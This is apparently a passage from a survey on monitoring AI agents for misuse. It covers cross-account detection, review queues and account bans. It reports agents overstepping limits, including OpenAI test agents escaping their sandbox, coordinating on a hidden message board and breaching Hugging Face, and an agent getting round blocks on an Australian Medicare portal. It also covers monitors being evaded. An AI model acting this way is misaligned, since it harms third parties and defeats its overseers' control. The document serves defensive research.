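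Whether these flags are errors depends on what the developer does with them. Pausing the agent achieves nothing, since it was about to stop anyway. But for account enforcement, the request is evidence about the user, and someone who tries to steal passwords may try again after a refusal. Pramod and colleagues count the flags as false positives but acknowledge that the request itself is grounds for suspicion. A developer could let a refusal cancel the pause but keep the flag in the account's history, though reviewers would still have to spend time on cases where nothing happened.

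A monitoring model can also refuse to audit a record. When Zhang and colleagues sent records to Claude Sonnet 5.5 for auditing, Anthropic's safeguards rejected 15 of the 347 requests from the tuned system, 14 of them in unsafe runs. In one case, the safeguards rejected a request because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently". Rewriting the audit instructions did not prevent the rejection, but deleting that word did.

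Zhang and colleagues cautiously treated each rejection as a detection. Fourteen of the tuned system's 59 detections were based only on a rejection. Without those 14, its recall could be as low as 55.6%, although it may be higher because the audit stopped after a rejection and didn't examine later actions. A company that rents its auditor from a model developer would have to plan for rejections, particularly since they are most likely in the runs it most wants to examine.

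### Determined attackers and figures from real use

All of these results come from attackers who were not trying to avoid the monitor. Pramod and colleagues state that good performance on their benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional abuse, but is not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. In a small trial, they had a model reword harmful runs to get them past the monitor. At most 5 of 40 runs of each kind got past, but the model could not change what the agent had done, whereas a live attacker could.

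The results are much worse when the attacker can choose the actions. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten attempts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In those attacks, the agent itself was the adversary and planned its actions to fit a cover story. A criminal who has to persuade an agent to cooperate has less control over its actions, so the failure rate for misuse probably lies between the two results.

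Training on known misconduct may not help much against new methods. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open-weight model on 153,581 examples to recognise misbehaviour by AI systems. The model improved mainly on misbehaviour that resembled those examples, and the gains did not carry over reliably to other kinds. The paper also tested 22 existing language models as monitors and found a consistent tradeoff between missed misbehaviour and false alarms. Its examples are mostly single answers, which should be easier to judge than a run of 70 messages.

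Figures from real use are hard to interpret. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but acknowledges that they can cause friction for legitimate users. The increase could come from better detection, a stricter policy or more false alarms.

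A fall in the number of blocks is just as ambiguous. *Claude Opus 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, notes that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Fable. At least part of the difference may come from policy, because Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities. A classifier that no longer blocks this work will trigger less often even if it is no better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

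Anthropic also reports that when it monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure excludes any attempts the monitor missed, and it doesn't measure misuse by criminal customers.

To measure recall in real use, a developer would have to know about the misuse its monitor did not flag. It could have people review a random sample of unflagged runs, but if one run in 10,000 is criminal, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one criminal run. Planting simulated attacks in real traffic, as Apollo Research did for auto mode, is more practical, though the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the simulations resemble what criminals do.

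## Detecting misuse spread across sessions and accounts

A trajectory classifier can check every message in a run and still miss misuse if the run contains only part of it. A user can divide a harmful project among several sessions or accounts so that none of them reveals its overall purpose. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extends this point to work split across different models: a model that never produces anything harmful can still contribute to harm when someone combines its output with another model's.

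Pharmacies have the same problem when criminals buy cold medicine to make illegal drugs. Each pharmacist sees one ordinary purchase, and only a shared register shows that the same person has bought from twenty pharmacies.

The formula that Pramod and colleagues use for the messages within a run carries over to sessions. If h is the harmful goal and τ_i is the record of session i, then

P(h | τ_i) ≈ 0 for every i, while P(h | τ_1, …, τ_n) → 1

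A monitor that reads one session at a time has only the evidence in that session. Lowering its threshold to catch misuse spread across sessions would also flag every honest user whose session looks the same as a misuser's.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the effect of dividing a harmful project into steps by giving nine models the same two projects in three ways. The attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when a single prompt contained the whole project, 26% when the steps came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully more vulnerable to divided projects.

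In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a test program that splits a cybersecurity task across separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that divided a task within one session, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

Anthropic uncovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by linking separate agent sessions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic also accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Many of the prompts looked harmless, and the distillation became visible only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated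 accounts.

### Remembering what one user has done

The simplest remedy is a "stateful" defence, which carries information over from a user's earlier requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that stores the user's past queries and the model's answers, and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, records what a user has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gives. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, the software adds any components the session produced to the user's inventory. If an attack needs n components and the inventory holds k of them, the software flags the user once k/n reaches a chosen threshold. With six components and a threshold of one half, the third component triggers the flag.

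Harmless sessions between the suspicious ones would lower an average score, but they remove nothing from this inventory. The inventory never shrinks, though, so a security consultant who builds training exercises for different clients could collect the same components over a year that a criminal would collect in a week. A developer would therefore probably want old entries to expire.

A monitor that reads the full log of all sessions may detect less misuse than one that reads only the most suspicious entries. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared these two approaches with a judge that reads one session at a time. The selective monitor read at most 50 entries and did best on both sets of tests. When the harm showed only across sessions, the other two lost roughly half of their recall, even though the full log fitted easily into the model's context. The experiment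 was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and a single family of models, and Azarafrooz works for a vendor, Intrinsec AI.

A memory tied to one account also fails to cover a user who has several, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge.

### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown and colleagues fill this gap by grouping requests by content, whoever sent them. Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

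1. A standard monitor, which is a small language model, reads the request and the session so far and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster of requests. If the nearest one is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and its centre shifts slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
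4. The cluster stores suspicious entries, drops duplicates and sorts the rest by score.
5. If the request scores high, or if its cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a cross-account judge reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. The judge, also a language model, then allows or refuses the request.

The software assigns request t, with embedding e_t, to the cluster j whose centre c_j has the largest similarity ⟨e_t, c_j⟩. If that similarity is below a threshold, τ_route, it opens a new cluster instead.

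A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set limit and at least k entries exceed a minimum score. Suppose k is 3, the limit is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Three requests from different accounts score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, too low for any of them to stand out alone. Each exceeds the minimum and together they add up to 1.65, so the judge examines the next request in that cluster.

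The software can cluster accounts without establishing that they have the same owner. This is useful when the names and payment details are false, but it can also put strangers in the same cluster.

### Cost and delay

Clio, the privacy-preserving tool described earlier, also groups similar conversations, but it does so in bulk. Rebuilding the clusters for every request would be too slow for a live check. With N stored transcripts, the work grows with N², because the software compares every transcript with every other. Comparing only the new request with all the old ones still takes N comparisons. Brown and colleagues compare it with the M cluster centres instead, which gives a cost per request of

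T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q × C

The first term is the work of computing the standard monitor's score, which is about the same however many users there are. The second is the work of comparing the new embedding, which has d numbers, with M centres and sorting the results. The last is the work C of calling the judge, where q is 1 if the software calls it and 0 if it does not.

For example, a service might hold a million transcripts in 5,000 clusters. The monitor would make 5,000 comparisons for each request instead of a million, whereas a full rebuild would take about 500 billion. These comparisons are simple arithmetic, and the judge is the slow part. Because q is 0 for nearly all requests, about 99% of the simulated traffic had negligible extra delay.

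That figure is relative to a standard monitor, so it assumes that the developer already runs a language model on every request. It also applies to single requests, and an agent that makes hundreds of them will probably have a slow one. But delay is not a strong objection to this design, because a user would hardly notice one extra model call in a long job.

The formula leaves out the loss of privacy. The buffers hold text from many customers, and the judge reads pieces of it side by side. A developer could not include customers whose content it has promised not to store. Keeping each customer's records in a separate encrypted store would protect privacy, but it would make accounts hard to compare, which would also help a criminal who has several.

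### Recall and time to detection

Brown and colleagues mixed their distributed attacks into recorded coding-agent and web-chat sessions, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times, with a new benign background each time. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused something.

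| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. The standard monitor had to disrupt about twice as many legitimate conversations to catch 85% of the campaigns.

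The stateful monitor was also faster. At a ratio of 100 to 1, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of the campaigns. These figures appear to be 99th percentiles, so they describe the slowest detections. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

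Brown and colleagues report that the monitor flagged misuse before it reached the most harmful stages. But an agent may take 25 steps in only minutes. The first refusal also stops only one request on one account, so the attacker's other accounts can continue until the developer acts on the rest of the cluster.

The researchers then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers could see its scores and cluster assignments, which were hidden from outsiders. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to manipulate the judge, and all 29 in which they divided a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect, because the testers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts.

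The exercise exposed two faults. The algorithm sometimes put related requests in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review, and it kept ambiguous entries in memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed it to compare each request with several related clusters and to give the judge only the strongest evidence. Because of these changes, the catch rates may not describe the final version of the monitor. The researchers concede that an attacker who puts enough effort into concealment can still complete part of a task.

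### Simulated traffic and real traffic

The test was easier than real monitoring in at least two ways. All the distributed attacks came from one program, with the same models in the same roles, so they may resemble one another more than the work of different criminals would. The harmful tasks were also security puzzles from public benchmarks, and the test's rules forbade all such work, so the monitor only had to distinguish security work from ordinary programming. A developer with verified defenders among its customers has to distinguish an attacker's security work from a defender's, which is much harder.

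Real misuse is also far rarer than one conversation in 100. Nobody outside the developers knows the true share, but the analysis of accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over a year covered only 832, which may not be all of them. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would disrupt about 14,700 legitimate conversations for every 100 harmful ones.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The matched results do not show how quickly, because the comparison with more benign traffic also allowed fewer false positives. The stateful monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points when benign traffic outnumbered misuse 10 to 1, and by about 11 points at 100 to 1. A standard monitor judges each conversation separately, so extra benign traffic cannot by itself reduce its recall. The drop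 in its recall from 75% to 55% must come mainly from the stricter limit on false positives, which probably also caused some of the stateful monitor's drop.

Research on model distillation suggests that colluding accounts are much harder to detect when they are a small share of the accounts examined. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested ways to find groups of accounts that are jointly distilling a model, using only the topics of their queries. On 17 held-out weeks of real chat traffic, the best detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none. But colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector had both a usable false-alarm rate and good recall,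 and fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

One detector's recall fell from 100% to zero as the share of colluding accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%. The colluding group would still have scored above the alarm threshold, but the detector could no longer pick out the right accounts to score. Brown and colleagues' monitor might have a similar problem if a growing number of ambiguous benign requests crowded its clusters, but nobody has tested it at such low shares.

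Comparing accounts may be more dependable for extending an investigation, when a developer already knows part of a campaign, than for starting one. Starting from 30% of the colluding accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of them, though its thresholds were fitted to the test and the size of the campaign was known in advance. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used the timing of requests for the same purpose. Starting from a fifth of the accounts in a group, it ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several kinds of automated traffic.

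### Innocent users in a suspicious group

Honest users also act alike. Hundreds of students ask about the same homework on the same evening, and many security teams ask agents about a serious software flaw within hours of it becoming public. Khilar argues that a detector can pick out a misuse campaign only when no innocent group looks more unusual that week.

This limits how often any detector can catch the campaign. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, independently of the other traffic, an innocent group sends queries in exactly the same pattern as the campaign. If the developer tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, no test based on the queries can catch the campaign more than α/π of the time. For example, if such a group appears in 20% of weeks and the developer tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, a test can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

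Legitimate use can look like misuse. In Khilar's tests, simulated groups that ran a standard set of maths problems from 3 or 10 accounts, as a customer might do to evaluate a model, set off one detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as real distillation prompts did. Timing can also mislead, because a company that spreads one queue of jobs over several of its own API keys produces the same pattern as a campaign. Khilar concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, "not why".

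Sessions are hard to link even in controlled conditions. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi et al., 2026) compared pairs of sessions by writing style and the order of tool calls to find attacks by the same outsider on different agents. Its method had an AUC of 0.82, while detectors designed for single sessions did little better than chance. At that AUC, a random unrelated pair still outscores a random pair from the same campaign 18% of the time. Because 10,000 sessions form about 50 million pairs, even a method that wrongly linked only 1% of unrelated pairs would create about 500,000 false links.

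The cross-account judge could add to the problem. Brown and colleagues instruct it to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. Five colleagues testing the same product for their employer would produce that strong evidence, and one tester who opens five sessions might too. However, under the instructions the judge should allow defensive work and should not refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities. The instructions also include a warning that the test's policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defenders.

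The harm from a mistake depends on the response. The monitor refuses only the current request, so a tester placed in the wrong cluster loses a step and can try again or appeal. If the developer banned every account in the cluster, one mistake could shut out a whole team. Even a correct alarm can flag innocent accounts. When one of Khilar's detectors caught a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluding, so at the lower end about one in seventeen was innocent. It also flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluding accounts, so banning the flagged accounts would have harmed some honest users and left most of the colluding accounts active.

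Developers can look for other links between accounts before they act. Anthropic attributed the distillation campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. In one campaign, it also found shared payment methods among the accounts. These signals help most when they are independent of the content, but for colleagues they often are not. People at the same firm share an office network, a company card and a project, so their accounts can match in both the signals and the content.

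Unrelated people can also share infrastructure. One reseller that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but some of the people whose requests went through them had no part in the distillation.

Khilar advises developers to have a person review an alarm before taking enforcement action. A reviewer can check facts that the similarity of the requests does not reveal, such as whether the accounts belong to a registered company, whether that company has permission to test the systems involved, and whether a stolen key explains one account's activity.

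## Review after the event: alerts, queues and delay

A reviewer can check who owns a suspicious account only after an alert arrives, which can take minutes to months. If a thief's agent has copied a customer database in the meantime, the reviewer can still ban the account and warn the victim, but nobody can get the data back.

### From the log to a decision

Suppose a thief runs an agent with the software company's stolen cloud credentials. The developer's servers log each prompt, tool call and result. A classifier scores the record and raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. An automated investigator, usually a more capable language model, reads the whole run. It either dismisses the alert or assigns it a category and severity and passes it to a person, who looks at the evidence and decides whether to close the case, pause the run or suspend the account.

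Logging, classification, queueing and response each add to the detection delay. Classification can add hours if it starts only after a run ends. Alerts then pile up because software raises them much faster than human reviewers can read them. The response can also be slow if the reviewer has no authority to stop the run or doesn't know where else the agent is working.

Reading an agent's record takes time too. One weekend in July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from that weekend. At ten seconds per event, one person would need about 47 hours to read them. Reviewers therefore depend on software to pick out the parts that matter, and they may never see evidence that the software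 leaves out.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its classifier has 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. An automated investigator then removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. A person needs ten minutes to review each remaining alert.

| Stage | Malicious sessions | Legitimate sessions | Time to review them all |
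|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 | Not feasible |
| Flagged by the classifier | 85 | About 100,000 | About 16,700 hours |
| Passed on by the investigator | 77 | About 1,000 | About 180 hours |

If π is the share of sessions that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are true is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With the classifier alone, about 0.085% of alerts, or one in 1,200, are true, and the developer would need about 2,100 people a day working eight-hour shifts to read every alert. With the investigator in place, about one alert in 14 is true, and 23 people a day could do the work.

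The size of the queue depends almost entirely on the false alerts. If the classifier's recall rose from 85% to 95%, reviewers would receive nine more true alerts a day, which would take them an hour and a half. If the investigator removed only 95% of the false alerts instead of 99%, the daily work would grow from 180 hours to about 850. A developer that can't hire more reviewers will be tempted to raise the thresholds, and some attackers will then go unnoticed. Even at the original settings, 23 of the 100 malicious sessions never reach a person, because the classifier misses 15 and the investigator wrongly dismisses about eight.

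Slight understaffing also causes long delays if it lasts. If reviewers worked a total of 170 hours a day instead of 180, the backlog would grow by nearly 60 alerts a day. After a month, a new alert would wait about 1.7 days. Reviewers can take the most severe alerts first, but the software only estimates severity, so a theft that looks minor would wait the longest.

The developer could avoid this wait by letting the investigator pause a run at once and having a person confirm the decision later. In the example, it would pause about 1,000 legitimate sessions a day, or one in 10,000, to interrupt 77 attacks. Many customers might tolerate pauses at that rate if reviewers cleared them quickly. Banning the accounts automatically would be much harder to defend, since 13 of every 14 banned customers would be innocent. The UK AI Security Institute found that monitors acting during a run improved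 safety more than review afterwards.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI has released figures from a working review system that monitors agents used by its own staff, not by customers. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports how the system worked in March 2026. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read coding sessions after they ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigned a category and a severity and alerted staff to suspicious cases.

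Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

This is about seven moderate alerts a day, which would take little more than an hour to read at ten minutes each. That is far less work than in the illustrative example, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI knows who its employees are, few of them are likely to be criminals, and the count leaves out any lower-severity alerts.

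OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the monitor's recall, because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary use. In addition, less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, though that could still be tens of thousands of sessions.

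The review helped prevent repeat incidents. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this, and revising it made such incidents less frequent but didn't end them. A half-hour delay hardly matters when fixing instructions, but it would matter a great deal in a three-hour theft in a single session, because the monitor would start reading only after the agent had copied everything.

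### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and no customer had told them to do it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then searched for the answers to the test, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might have them.

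The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity has knocked out Artifactory, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
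| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity around Artifactory |
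| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

More than eight and a half days passed between the first theft of secrets and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI had no alert for 97% of that time. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack on its own and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

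OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained full control of a server. The alert came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in California. OpenAI doesn't say whether the hour slowed its response, but attackers often prefer such hours, as Sophos found in its ransomware cases.

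A faster classifier would not have prevented the failure of 27 June, because the alert was correct and the responders had two weeks to act before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

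The response of 5 July was more forceful. Staff took Artifactory offline, removed a shared password and blocked the flaw they had found. This closed that route but did not address the agents' behaviour, and within two days of the rebuild the agents had found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know of the message board or see how much the communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and the responders in June had identified it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

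The illustrative arithmetic counts a true alert as a success once it reaches a person, which overstates how well the system works. If reviewers act correctly on 80% of the true alerts they see, they stop only about 61 of the 77 attacks that reach them. A developer that tests only its classifiers would overlook this loss.

Stopping the agents also took more than a single command. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models that had driven the intrusion, but it found another copy still in use on 29 July. Staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, because an agent might have used any remaining account to get back in. On 19 July, agents running a different model had already regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind. When a customer's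 agent is at fault, the developer can cut off the model by suspending the account, but the victim has to find and remove whatever the agent left on its systems.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran after the incident, that the safeguards in its commercial products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. Its technical report gives three kinds of evidence. The commercial classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions of the coding product Codex reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews sensitive actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run that OpenAI tested.

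The claim is plausible, but it supports monitoring less than it first appears to. ExploitGym consists of the kind of work the classifiers are designed to block, so the agents might never have got far enough to need the internet. In that case, restriction would have prevented the incident. The reviewing model is closer to a monitor, but it flagged most of the dangerous actions, not all. That would be enough if a single flag ended the run. If a flag blocked only that action, the agent could try something else, and these agents were unusually persistent. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on an incident it already understood.

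OpenAI's monitors that read an agent's reasoning were not running on these tests in July. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Hindsight probably helped, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The page would also have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the agents, which the staff on call had declined to do in June.

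### Faster alerts and a different default

In August 2026, OpenAI described a new procedure for deciding whether to pause a model's activity. About a month earlier, it had reported pausing internal access to a model trained for very long tasks. Under the new procedure, if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This limit is in addition to the 30-minute target for sending the alert.

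The change of default may matter more than the speed. In June the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the August procedure uncertainty is a reason to pause. The scanning that set off the June alert had really happened, so nobody could have dismissed the alert as a false positive. But it came from a separate security tool, so the procedure would have helped only if OpenAI had also applied it to that tool's alerts.

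Suppose the system detects a steady three-hour theft after five minutes and staff use all the time the procedure allows. The alert arrives 35 minutes after the theft begins and the pause comes at 65 minutes, by which time the agent has copied 36% of the data. In the earlier example, an automatic pause after five minutes kept the loss to about 3%.

According to its technical report, OpenAI is working on automatically ending a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. It is also building tools to find and halt every run of a particular kind, which would have shortened the search for remaining copies in July.

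The two half-hour limits cover only the delay after the system detects something, so a theft that looked like maintenance at first could run for two hours before the limits took effect. The requirement to pause applies to the most severe alerts, so a serious case could continue without a pause if its severity were rated too low.

A pause also does more harm when the agent belongs to a customer. OpenAI decides how much delay to accept in its own research, whereas a customer may lose a night's work to someone else's false alarm. OpenAI has nevertheless added similar monitoring to all tool use in the public release of Astra, which it says takes significant computation. This system targets agents that exceed their authority rather than criminal customers.

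### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the company took much longer to notice. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in another internal test without the usual safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent got round repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

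Documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November show how long each stage took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, used to calculate the durations in the table.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at OpenAI has recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
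| OpenAI's email waits in an inbox | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. The 84 days in the Tom's Hardware headline run from 18 June, still the date in the United States when the agent got in, to the email.

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it searched the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An advantage of asynchronous review is that a developer that keeps its logs can search them again with a better monitor, or with a new idea of what to look for, and find incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. Under the 30-day retention that applies to many customers' data, the record of an unflagged breach in June might have been deleted by 12 August.

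The delay after the discovery is harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, because a false report would have wasted the time of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. But the agency confirmed the flaw within about four days of reading the email, including a weekend. OpenAI could have sent a short, provisional warning first and the details later.

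It also sent the warning to a public mailbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the mailbox tended to attract hoaxes. The email therefore joined a second queue of mostly unreliable alerts, at the victim's end, which the developer's investment in faster classifiers could not speed up. If OpenAI had noticed the breach within an hour and every later stage had taken as long as it did, the portal would still have stayed open for about five weeks.

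The delay probably did little harm in this case. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and the agent had read the files on the first morning, before any review could have helped. But the flaw that let the agent in remained during those 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. An earlier warning would have let the agency fix it sooner.

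## Account bans and how offenders return

Once a reviewer confirms that a customer is misusing an agent, the developer can stop the account at once with a ban, but the offender may return the next day with a new one. The ban's effect depends on how long the offender had already been active, how difficult or expensive it is for them to open a new account, and whether they fear any consequence worse than losing an account.

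### The enforcement ladder

Developers can take several steps short of a ban. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists blocking more requests, lowering an account's quota, making the user log in again and moving the account to a lower access tier. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* adds issuing warnings, and placing whole organisations on hold after unusual activity. The table arranges the steps from mildest to most severe.

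| Step | What the developer does | What an innocent customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the user that their requests seem to break the rules | Almost nothing |
| Lower limits | Cuts the quota or withdraws some capabilities | Speed, and some tasks |
| Re-verification | Asks the user to log in again or prove their identity | A few minutes and some privacy |
| Suspension | Stops access until a review | Work in progress |
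| Ban | Ends access unless an appeal succeeds | The account and the tools built on it |
| Removal of linked accounts | Bans every account it connects with the offender | Colleagues' access too |

The lower steps suit weak evidence. In the earlier review queue example, where only about one alert in 14 was true, a developer could reasonably ask all 14 users to log in again. This also helps against theft, since someone who has stolen only a key may not have the owner's password. For API customers, Anthropic ties warnings to the level of violations across the whole account. A company that builds its product on Claude may therefore receive a warning because of a few of its users, and can remove them before it loses access.

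A warning also alerts a criminal to the monitoring, so a developer may skip the lower steps when the misuse is serious. In the weapons-development cases it disrupted, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved. Developers link accounts through signals such as payment details, network addresses, timing and habits of use, which can also connect innocent colleagues. In one case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team building software for attack drones, although the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine prevented the team from moving its weapons work to the other eight, but it also ended the freelance work.

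### What a ban does to an offender

A ban interrupts the offender's work, which helps most when the harm takes a long time to build up. Anthropic banned an operation that it traced to a French advertising agency before the agency's 70 or so fake news sites had found a real audience. The ban may be only part of the reason, because such operations often fail to reach an audience anyway. A ban helps less if the offender already has what they need. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guided rockets had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban could not stop the group from using it.

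The offender also needs a new account to return, often with a new email address, phone number and means of payment. They lose whatever the old account stored, but agents make this loss easy to limit. One espionage group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so it could probably have continued from a new account where it had stopped.

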